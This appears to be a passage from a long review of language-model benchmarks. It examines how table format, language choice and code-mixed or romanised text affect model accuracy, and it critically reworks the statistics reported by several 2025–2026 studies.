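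Table structure affected accuracy more than format did. In Markdown, accuracy was 84.5% on tables with one plain row of headings, 78.7% on tables with merged cells and 73.5% on tables with several levels of headings. LTEM marks merged cells explicitly, but it scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than Markdown on the same groups. Merged cells apparently make a question harder even when the format shows where they are.

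The choice of questions may understate the effect of format, though. A model wrote the questions and answers, and Kim and colleagues kept only those on which two small models gave the same answer. This filter removes faulty questions, but it also removes hard ones, where a clearer format would be most likely to help.

### HTML against Markdown in other tests

Tables from technical standards are a better test than ordinary web tables, because models may already know some of the web tables' contents, which could hide a format effect. In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from mobile-network standards. Without the table, no general-purpose model scored above 41%. They then supplied the table in different formats and took each model's most frequent answer over 16 attempts.

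| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | – |

HTML came first for five of the seven models, but it never beat Markdown by more than two percentage points, or ten questions out of 500. A score of 85% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the consistency across models is better evidence for HTML than any one model's result.

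Ezzakri and colleagues attribute HTML's lead to markup that shows explicitly how cells relate to each other, and to the large amount of HTML in web training data. They attribute the Llama models' better results with Markdown to a different mix of training data. They tested none of these explanations, and Markdown's lead over HTML was only three questions for the smaller Llama model and two for the larger. Training exposure can also explain any result after the fact, since one can always suppose that a model's best format is the one it saw most. Testing the idea would require first counting how often each format appears in the training data.

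Evidence from agents, models that search files and use tools over many steps, is similarly weak. Databricks' *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) has 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. HTML tables gave the best results for 7 of 11 agents, by modest margins, and the company's researchers suggest exposure to HTML in training as the reason. But if each agent were equally likely to do better with HTML or with one rival format, HTML would still lead for at least 7 of 11 about 27% of the time. Giving agents properly parsed documents helped more, raising their scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms.

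With more questions, the difference between HTML and Markdown largely disappears. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, gave 2,000 questions to five open models. Three did better with HTML and two with Markdown, by about two points at most, and for most models the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Step-by-step reasoning raised every model's score but didn't reliably reduce the effect of format. Llama 3.1 8B scored one point higher with HTML when it answered directly, but four points higher with Markdown when it reasoned first.

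Wang and colleagues also found that with HTML, the models' early layers spread their attention over more of the table, perhaps because HTML has so many tags. In deeper layers, the internal representations of the two versions became more alike. That would explain why accuracy differs so little, although they saw the convergence in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

Table search shows a similar pattern. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested search models on collections of near-identical tables in which only one table contained the answer. One model ranked the right table first 19% to 26% of the time, depending on which of six formats the tables were in. In every format, its main difficulty was telling the tables apart.

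### Tables as images

Giving the model a picture of the table avoids flattening it, so columns stay vertical and merged headings look merged. In TeleTables, however, pictures gave much worse results than HTML. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 85.6% with HTML to 77.2% with pictures, and Gemma 27B fell from 81.0% to 53.8%. Each picture also took up about 11,600 tokens, compared with about 1,200 for HTML.

Kwok and colleagues got the opposite result with a newer and much smaller vision model, Qwen3-VL 8B. On questions about Wikipedia tables it scored 81.8% with images, 72.2% with JSON and 71.2% with Markdown. It also took fewer steps with images. On two other sets of questions, images beat both text formats by only one to seven points, and each score had a standard deviation of about three points.

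The two experiments differ in several ways. The telecoms tables contain formulas, footnotes and long runs of codes, which a model has to read without getting a single character wrong. Kwok and colleagues also had their model work through each table over several turns, so a small misreading of the layout could affect every later step. Neither experiment isolates the effect of any one of these differences. Together, the two results make it hard to claim that current models generally read text better than pictures, or the reverse.

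Table images can also be encoded in fewer tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compressed each table image to 64 tokens. With two of the models tested, the compressed images scored between 0.7 points lower and 8.5 points higher than Markdown and used 8% to 35% fewer tokens overall.

### Uploaded files

Most people upload a table as a file and leave software to convert it for the model. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested this whole process in services from four companies, running GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. They saved each of 1,000 cases, including medical exam questions, patient records and credit-card accounts, as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. On average, the decision depended on the file format in 41.33% of cases.

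This is far more than any of the table experiments suggests. Most of the serious losses involved CSV. Average accuracy on the patient records was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV. The largest drop was 56 points, for Alibaba's service.

The medical exam questions show how much depended on the service:

| Service | Markdown | JSON | CSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.8 | +0.3 | −52.3 |
| Anthropic | −0.4 | +1.5 | −25.2 |
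| Google | −0.8 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Alibaba | −0.5 | −16.6 | +1.6 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with plain text. With CSV files, OpenAI's service lost more than half its accuracy on these questions, while Google's lost almost none. CSV is a very common data format, so rarity is unlikely to be the cause, although exam questions split into spreadsheet cells are unusual in CSV files. File handling is a more likely cause. OpenAI's service extracted the contents of uploaded files by running code, while Google's and Anthropic's inserted the contents into the model's input. Changing the file format therefore also changed what the model received, so the results can't show how well the model itself reads CSV.

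Some of the disagreement was due to chance, because the services sometimes made different decisions when given the same input again. With CSV patient records, OpenAI's service made the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of cases, compared with more than 95% for each of the other formats. Zhang and colleagues also took the majority decision of three runs. On the exam questions and patient records, this reduced the share of cases with conflicting decisions by an average of only 7 percentage points, which suggests that most of the disagreement was systematic. However, three runs are too few to average out much noise when decisions vary as widely as they did with the CSV records.

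Converting every file to the best-performing format before giving it to the model removed nearly all the disagreement, as was almost inevitable once the files no longer differed in format. The gain in accuracy is more informative. On patient records that arrived as CSV, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 69.9% to 98.7% when the files were converted to Markdown.

Anthropic's service had similar scores on the exam questions in Markdown (55.4%) and JSON (57.2%), but its decisions differed between the two formats on 16% of them. In one credit-card case, Google's service predicted from a Markdown file that the customer would default, citing a late payment and the outstanding balance. Given the same record in JSON, it predicted no default and included the customer's age, sex and marital status in its evidence. The reasons a model lists may not be what determined its answer, but anyone who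 had to justify the decision would rely on them.

### Rarity, structure or length

A newly invented format most directly tests whether rarity explains the results for tables. LTEM tables were absent from the models' training data, apart from whatever resembles ordinary Markdown, yet the models read them as accurately as HTML with only a few lines in the prompt explaining the new symbols. Kim and colleagues also replaced the symbols with alternatives, such as `{c:2}` instead of `<<`, and GPT-5's accuracy didn't change significantly in any of five comparisons. For a capable model, a brief explanation can evidently make up for a lack of training examples. But LTEM borrows much of its form from Markdown, so the experiment doesn't show that models would read a completely unfamiliar format as well.

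The results for LaTeX also count against rarity as the explanation. Kim and colleagues repeated their test on HiTab, a set of real tables with complex headings, mostly from Wikipedia and statistical reports. LaTeX moved from last place to second, scoring 29.2% to HTML's 29.5%, although the amount of LaTeX in the models' training data was the same. With 515 questions, the order of the top few formats means little, but the results show no sign of a general LaTeX penalty.

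Length can't explain the results for small tables. In both of Kim and colleagues' tests, HTML was the longest format and came first or second, while CSV was the shortest and came fifth and last. Length may matter more in long documents. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* found that Markdown used 8% to 17% fewer tokens than HTML. Markdown's accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below HTML's to 1.2 points above it on one set of questions, but from 0.5 points below to 4.7 points above on questions about long financial documents.

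Table size has a much larger effect than the choice of markup. In TeleTables, Qwen3 32B answered every question correctly on tables of under 500 tokens but only about 80% on the largest and most complex ones. Qwen2.5 7B fell to 27% on those tables. Larger tables also tend to have more merged cells and more rows to compare, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from that of structure.

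The clearest sign that structure matters comes from questions about the layout itself. *TABVERSE* (2026) asked models to count rows and columns, among other tasks:

| Model | Task | HTML | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Count rows | 52.3% | 34.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Count columns | 80.0% | 99.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | Count rows | 81.1% | 51.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | Count columns | 89.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% |

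Qwen2.5 7B counted rows less accurately in LaTeX than in any other format, but it counted columns in LaTeX almost perfectly. A LaTeX table normally opens with a code such as `{lrr}`, which has one letter per column, so the model can count the columns without reading the table. There is no such code for rows. This is a likelier explanation than the rarity of LaTeX, which should hurt both tasks equally. Questions about a table's contents rarely depend on such counts, which would explain why format affects them much less.

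GPT-4's scores on rare ciphers were far worse than any of the results for unfamiliar table formats. The words and numbers in a table stay readable in every text format, and the model only has to match each cell to its heading. To read a cipher, the model must first apply the rule to every letter. An unfamiliar encoding or format is therefore likely to lower scores most when the model has to carry out a long procedure before it can use what it knows, unless it can reason through the steps or run code.

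Higher accuracy after training on a format doesn't necessarily show that unfamiliarity was the problem. Kim and colleagues trained three small models on 3,472 questions about LTEM tables, which raised their accuracy from 36–54% to 71–76%. But one of them, Qwen3 4B, gained 27 points on plain grids and 23 on tables with one simple row of headings, where LTEM is almost identical to Markdown. It gained 51 points on questions that compare values and 17 on simple lookups. Much of what it learned must have been how to answer this kind of question.

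Unfamiliarity with a format may matter more when a model writes a table than when it reads one. Kim and colleagues had three models reconstruct tables from a description in words, and scored the results from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the original. HTML scored 0.91, LaTeX 0.75, MultiMarkdown 0.73, LTEM 0.72, CSV 0.62 and Markdown 0.55. Markdown and CSV probably came last because they can't represent merged cells. LTEM can, and it matched HTML in the reading test, but it scored well below HTML here. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because the models had seen much more HTML. HTML's many repeated tags may also have raised its similarity score. Even so, the result resembles the one for Pig Latin, where GPT-4 read rare variants about as well as common ones but wrote them less accurately.

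## Parallel benchmarks: the same tasks in many languages

Unlike converting a table from HTML to Markdown, translating a question into Amharic changes every word and requires a translator. A parallel benchmark is a test with the same questions and correct answers in several languages. Its main result is the difference between a model's score in English and its score in another language. A model that is bad at mathematics is bad at it in both languages, so that weakness largely cancels out. The remaining difference comes from the change of language and any errors the test's builders introduced.

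### Four ways to build the test

Machine translation is the cheapest way to build a parallel benchmark. A mistranslated question may have no right answer, and a tester who doesn't notice will blame the model. Such mistakes are most likely in languages with little data, so they make the gap the tester is trying to measure look larger than it is.

Professional translators also make mistakes. For *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) hired professionals to translate five existing tests into Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers checked a sample from three of the tests. They judged about 95% of the reading-comprehension translations accurate, but only 90.75% of the maths problems. Translated text also tends to follow the wording of the original, which may favour models trained on a lot of translated text.

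Questions written locally in each language avoid translation, but they differ from one language to another. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) gives the example of INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions that tests German on driving licences and French on other topics. A lower score in French might only mean that the French topics were harder.

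How questions are selected can distort scores further. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors, and kept only those that at least two of five models misjudged. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of 53 models scored 0.36. The same model scored 0.94 on errors that the linguists hadn't selected for difficulty. Because each language has its own set of sentences, Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between languages.

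In round-trip translation, a model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Fijian, and then translates the result back in a separate request. A judge compares the two English sentences, so the tester needs neither a reference translation nor a judge who reads Fijian. But because nobody checks the Fijian, the test can miss a bad translation if the second step happens to undo its mistakes. A good translation can also score low if the model makes mistakes translating it back, so a low score doesn't show whether the model failed at writing Fijian or at reading it.

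### Round trips through 29 languages

M-GATE's translation test sends the same 100 English sentences through 29 languages, so its scores are comparable between languages. Three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. If *m* is their average rating, the score is

S = (m − 1) / 4,

which runs from 0 to 1. The judges don't penalise rewording. If "raining cats and dogs" comes back as "raining heavily", it can still get full marks.

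The low-resource group has ten languages with little presence online, from Kyrgyz and Tagalog, each at about 0.01% of Common Crawl, to Fijian and Dzongkha at 0.0001%. For each language group, Burkert and colleagues fitted a trend line to the models' best results by release date, which ranges from May 2024 to June 2026.

| Languages | Start of trend | End of trend |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.82 | 0.85 |
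| Low-resource | 0.33 | 0.51 |

A score of 0.51 corresponds to a rating of about 3, which the judges' instructions define as keeping the core meaning but losing a substantive part of it. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages, or a rating of about 4, where only minor details are missing. These figures come from the 50 sentences that were hardest for four strong models, so scores on ordinary text would probably be higher.

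The group average also hides the weakest languages. Averaged over all models, Portuguese scores 0.89 and German 0.88, while Guarani scores 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Across the 29 languages, the score has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese, the main exception, has one of the smallest shares but scores about 0.74, perhaps because it is an official language of the European Union, with many professionally translated documents. A language's share of the web can therefore understate how much useful text a model has seen in it.

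The information most often lost from the hardest sentences was who did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". This also happened in high-resource languages, so the test partly measures the difficulty of translation in general.

Three professional linguists rated 300 of the round trips to check the judges. Their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the judges' averages, and the agreement was as good for low-resource languages as for the others. But the linguists, like the judges, saw only the English, so their ratings confirm that the judges compare English sentences well but don't show whether the text in between was good Dzongkha. M-GATE also leaves out languages with competing spellings or scripts and doesn't test code-mixed text.

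### How a ceiling exaggerates the narrowing

From one end of the trend to the other, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. Low-resource scores rose by 0.18 and high-resource scores by only 0.03. But high-resource scores started at 0.82, so they could have risen by 0.18 only by reaching the maximum score of 1.

One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the missing meaning the newer models recovered:

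(new score − old score) / (ceiling − old score).

With a ceiling of 1, this gives 27% for low-resource languages and 17% for high-resource ones. Low-resource languages still improved faster, but by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 6.

The highest attainable score may be lower than 1, because some English sentences have no exact equivalent and judges can be strict. If it were 0.9, the shares would be 32% for low-resource languages and 38% for high-resource ones, reversing their order. That is probably too low, since Portuguese already averages 0.89 across all the models, including weak ones. Still, the highest attainable score is unknown, and a modest change in it can change which group improved faster.

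The rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is better evidence than the narrowing, because scores in that range are far from any ceiling. But it compares different models rather than following one system over time. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the starting value is uncertain.

### Chains of four languages

Skorobogat and colleagues used a longer round trip, in which each of 200 English texts passes through four languages before returning to English, along eight routes. A single model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it keeps at least 80 out of 100 points. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for five of the 22 model versions tested.

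| Model | High-resource routes | Medium-resource routes | Low-resource routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.3 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

The fall on low-resource routes looks far steeper than in M-GATE, largely because each text is translated several times in a row. One of the two low-resource routes runs from English through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani and back to English, so four of its five translations are into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If each of those four preserved the meaning 80% of the time and the step into Portuguese never failed, 0.8⁴ or 41% of texts would survive. Gemini 3 Flash had a pass rate of 40% on this route, so its individual translations could still be right most of the time.

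A chain's result also doesn't show which language caused the failure. On the other low-resource route, through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass rate of 78.5% and Gemma 4 31B had 60%. Gemma's pass rate on the route through Quechua and Guarani was only 4%, so an average over the two routes would not reflect its performance on either.

Skorobogat and colleagues support their method by showing that ranking models by round-trip pass rate gives nearly the same order as user votes on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers (rank correlation 0.94). The comparison covers only six model versions and seven well-resourced languages, so it doesn't show whether the scores in Quechua are reliable.

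The two round-trip studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps translation. In M-GATE, letting a model reason before it translates raised the score in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that reasoning often hurts translation, but their own results are more favorable to it. Of the seven models they tested with and without reasoning, five did better overall with it and six did better on the low-resource routes, though four did worse on informal text.

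### Scores by language from OpenAI and Google

A single multilingual average can hide a language in which a model barely works. In its 2024 documentation for GPT-4o, OpenAI gave separate scores for five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English, 62.1 in Swahili, 27.3 in Yoruba, 26.9 in Northern Sotho, 26.1 in Hausa and 6.1 in Amharic. The average for the five African languages is 29.7, which is less than half the Swahili score and almost five times the Amharic one. GPT-4o mini scored 42.7 in Amharic and 93.9 in English. Both models are long out of date.

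The number of languages a model supports is even less informative. Google DeepMind's download page for *Gemma 4 31B* gives the number as over 140, but the model passed only 4% of texts on the route through Quechua and Guarani.

DEEPSEA gives more recent and more detailed results for Google's models. Google researchers wrote it, so the company was in effect testing its own models alongside its competitors'. The test covers Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource languages, and Malay, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Sundanese, Khmer, Lao and Burmese as low-resource ones. The next table compares Gemini 3.7 Flash, a frontier model, with Gemma 3 27B, an open model.

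| Task | Gemini: English | Gemini: high | Gemini: low | Gemma: English | Gemma: high | Gemma: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Science questions | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| Summaries | 37.4 | 36.4 | 36.2 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| Translation from English (lower is better) | – | 2.4 | 3.5 | – | 2.9 | 6.1 |

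In maths and science, the frontier model scores almost as well in the low-resource languages as in English. Its maths score is 2.8 points lower, which is less than the share of maths translations that the checkers found inaccurate, so translation errors could explain some or all of the gap. The average doesn't hide a very low score in one language either. Han and colleagues broke down the results by language for a slightly older model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored above 92% in maths and above 83% in science in all twelve.

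These tasks require little command of the language, though. A model has to read a short question and produce a number or a letter, and it can reason in English in between. Models were at least as accurate when told to reason in English as when they reasoned in the language of the question, and the advantage was usually larger in low-resource languages.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that translated maths tests don't measure language ability at all. They found that six model versions ranked almost the same on a translated maths test as on an English one, and that most wrong answers came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. That is a good reason not to use such a test to decide which of two models is better at Thai, but one model's scores can still be compared across languages. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, solved 93.2% of DEEPSEA's maths problems in English and 36.2%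 in the low-resource languages, even though the mathematics was the same.

Reading comprehension shows a larger loss, about six points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model has to copy its answer from a passage, and the scoring counts how many words match. Models did worst in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, partly because they misread the text and partly because they often answered in Western digits when the passage used local numerals, which loses marks even if the number is right. Some models also confused related languages. *Lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in neighbouring Cebuano, and some models given an Ilocano maths problem started reasoning about health.

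The gap is clearest in translation into the target language. Gemini 3.7 Flash's error score is almost 50% higher for the low-resource languages than for the high-resource ones. These scores come from an automatic metric, and such metrics are less reliable for languages with little data. But M-GATE found a gap in the same direction using a method that doesn't require the judge to read the language. Summarization scores show almost no loss, even though the summaries are also written in the target language. These scores measure overlap with one reference summary and are low even in English, so they may be too crude to detect bad writing.

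Near parity also depends on which languages count as low-resource. DEEPSEA puts Filipino in its high-resource group, while M-GATE puts Tagalog, the language Filipino is based on, in its low-resource group. No language in DEEPSEA is as rare online as Fijian or Dzongkha. The results show that a frontier model can do school maths in Lao almost as well as in English, but not whether it can do so in Dzongkha.

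DEEPSEA also provides some evidence on how much tokenisers matter. GPT-5's tokeniser splits Lao into nearly seven times as many tokens as the equivalent English, while Gemini 3 Pro's splits it into 2.3 times as many. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, tied with Gemini 3.7 Flash for the best translation scores. If its tokeniser resembles GPT-5's, the extra tokens make the model expensive to use in Lao but not much worse at translating it.

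### Using a website in Amharic

A web agent reads pages and fills in forms over many steps, so a small misunderstanding early on can make the later steps fail. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Every language version of a site used the same code and underlying records. Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the translation, which native speakers checked. Each agent attempted 450 text-based tasks per language.

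| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1% | −13.1 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −15.8 |
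| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | −1.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

The figures for the other languages are changes from English in percentage points. Seven of the eight models did worst in Amharic. The exception, GPT-6 Luna, did worst in Urdu, but by only 0.9 points, or about four tasks, which could easily be chance.

An agent that had completed a shopping task in English failed the same task in Bengali. It found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter, so it bought something too expensive. This error differs from a wrong answer in a maths test because the agent has already acted on its mistake.

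None of these models lost as little as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in science, but the results aren't comparable because the three closed models are small, cheap versions and Monjur and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Luna also lost more than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages, so newer releases don't always have smaller gaps.

In the experiment, having to dismiss a cookie notice and an advertisement was a larger obstacle than language. When the websites showed both, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language, including English.

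### Frontier models and small open models

In the table of web agents, Gemma 3 4B seems to suffer least from the change of language because it completed few tasks even in English. Its success rate fell from 12.7% in English to 6.0% in Amharic, a loss of more than half, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept more than nine-tenths of its successes. Very low scores can hide a gap between languages, just as scores near the maximum can exaggerate how much a gap has closed. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.9% to 6.4%, which makes it close to useless in Amharic.

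English scores can make a small model look almost as good as a large one. On DEEPSEA's maths problems, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Qwen2.5 7B by 6 points in English but by 60 in the low-resource languages. In translation, the small model's error score for those languages was five times as high.

Size isn't the only difference between the two, since Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2026. DEEPSEA also tested several of Google's Gemma models, which allows a rough separation of size from age:

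| Model | Maths: English | Maths: low-resource | Translation errors: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (older) | 93.2 | 71.4 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.8 | 77.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 6.1 |

In low-resource maths, going from 12 to 27 billion parameters within one generation added 6.4 points, while moving to the next generation at the same size added 12.2. The newer 12B model also beat the older 27B one. On low-resource routes in the round-trip chains, Gemma 3 27B passed 1% of texts and Gemma 4 31B passed 32%, more than an open model with 397 billion parameters. Training data seems to matter at least as much as model size, although none of these comparisons isolates it from other changes between generations.

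SEA-LION v4 27B, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scored within a point of Gemma 3 27B on all five tasks in the low-resource languages, although Han and colleagues describe regional training as a vital strategy. Training on the task itself may help more. Monjur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 450 of their web tasks, spread over all five languages. Both models improved by around five points on the remaining tasks, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the websites, because the remaining tasks used the same six sites.

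In a small study of Kazakh and Mongolian, one weak model distorted the average results. For *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian and gave them to eight models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. On average, the models scored 13.8 percentage points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. But the open model Aya Expanse scored 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian, partly because it often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz. Without it, the average gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. The five models that Beibitkhan classes as mainly English, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost only 4 to 5 points. The other two, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, lost about 12 points in Kazakh and 16 in Mongolian. All of these figures are rough because the study had so few questions and only one author.

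## Benchmarks of code-mixed and romanised text

Parallel benchmarks normally contain text in each language's standard script, with no English mixed in, but many people don't write that way to their friends or to a chatbot. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of 1,451 papers, describes code-mixing as common in conversation, messaging and social media but scarce in available training data. Part of the reason is that newspapers and government offices publish in one language and one spelling on pages that web crawlers can copy, while families' chat messages stay private.

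Latin letters are popular because people can type a word as it sounds on a phone keyboard. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to a maternal health charity in India. The senders used Latin letters for 82% of the Hindi messages, 73% of the Telugu ones and 39% of the Marathi ones. Most benchmarks write Hindi in Devanagari, the less common script for Hindi in this sample.

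### One question in three forms

"Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" means "What do I have to do to get this loan?" The example comes from Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*. More formal Hindi has its own word for "loan":

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Native script | इस ऋण के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? |
| Romanised | Is rin ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Mixed and romanised | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |

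The Devanagari version takes almost 90 bytes and the romanised one 38, but fewer bytes don't guarantee fewer tokens. A tokeniser that has learned common Hindi words in Devanagari can store each as one piece, but may have to split the romanised "padega" into fragments. Latin letters also create false matches, since a tokeniser may give the romanised "is", which means "this", the same token as the English verb. In the mixed version, the ordinary English word "loan" gives the model a clue to the topic even if it reads the rest badly.

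Hindi spelling varies much more in Latin letters than in Devanagari. करना ("to do") has one standard spelling in Devanagari, but people write "karna" or "krna", and a tokeniser turns these into different sequences. One of the WhatsApp messages reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The sender spelled the word for "what" as both "kya" and "ky".

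### Natural and machine-written text

Researchers rarely have enough real messages for a benchmark, so they usually ask a language model to write mixed text. *CodeMixBench* (2025), for example, had a GPT model mix the languages of existing parallel texts. This method lets researchers hold a question's content fixed, but the resulting text lacks some of what makes real messages hard. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) lists features of natural Hindi-English text that its own artificial version lacked: inconsistent switching points, borrowed discourse markers, variable spelling and each speaker's personal style.

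| Test | Who wrote the mixed or romanised text | Same content in every version? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMixQA | GPT-5.2 | Yes |
| Indi-RomCoM | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, with transliteration software | Yes |
| Script Gap, WhatsApp messages | Patients and carers | No |
| Script Gap, translated health questions | GPT-4o | Yes |

### CodeMixQA and the 11% drop

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, a benchmark built from 1,000 hard factual questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The benchmark mixes English with 12 other languages. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Latin letters, which brings the total to 16 variants.

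GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways. One version switched words at random, and another was meant to mix the languages naturally. A third kept English grammar and inserted words from the other language, and the fourth kept the other language's grammar and inserted English words. Eleven models then answered the questions, none of them a current frontier model.

| Model | Original English | Average of the mixed versions | Relative loss |
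|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.2 | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 20.8 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 16.5 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0% |

Winata and colleagues report an average drop of about 11% but give no formula. The figure must be relative, since the average score over all 11 models fell by only 2.3 points, from 16.9 to 14.6. The loss calculated from these two averages is 13.5%. Averaging the models' individual percentage losses gives 11.8%, which is closer to the published figure. The results differ because the second method gives low-scoring models as much weight as GPT-4.1. Qwen3 4B appears unaffected by mixing, but its score was already very low without it.

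Some of the loss may also come from bad questions. Native speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well a sample of the mixed questions preserved the original meaning. Most languages scored close to 4 or above, but Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, scored about 2.7. GPT-4.1 also did worst in Toba Batak, and its low score there could be due to flaws in the questions GPT-5.2 wrote as much as to GPT-4.1's difficulty understanding them.

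### Does denser mixing make questions easier?

Winata and colleagues also concluded that models coped better with denser mixing. They measured density with the code-mixing index,

CMI = (N − m + P) / N,

where *N* is the number of words, *m* the number in the sentence's most common language and *P* the number of switches between languages. The loan question has eight words, seven of them Hindi, and switches into English and back again, so its index is (8 − 7 + 2) / 8 = 0.375.

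The version with English grammar was the densest in most languages and had the highest average score, 14.9 against 14.4 to 14.6 for the others. This result depends heavily on two related models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, which scored two and three points higher with English grammar than with the other language's grammar. Averaged over the remaining nine models, all four versions scored between 13.5 and 13.6.

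Even with all 11 models included, density is a doubtful explanation. In native-script Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, the English-grammar version had the best average score despite having the lowest density (tied with one other version in Bengali). This suggests that the advantage comes from English grammar. In Hindi, however, the English-grammar version had both the lowest density and the lowest score.

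The index also doesn't show which language dominates. An eight-word English sentence with one Hindi noun in the middle gets the same 0.375 as the loan question, though it should be much easier for a model trained mostly on English. In Japanese, density rose from 0.20 with Japanese grammar to 0.63 with English grammar, and much of that increase probably came from the added English.

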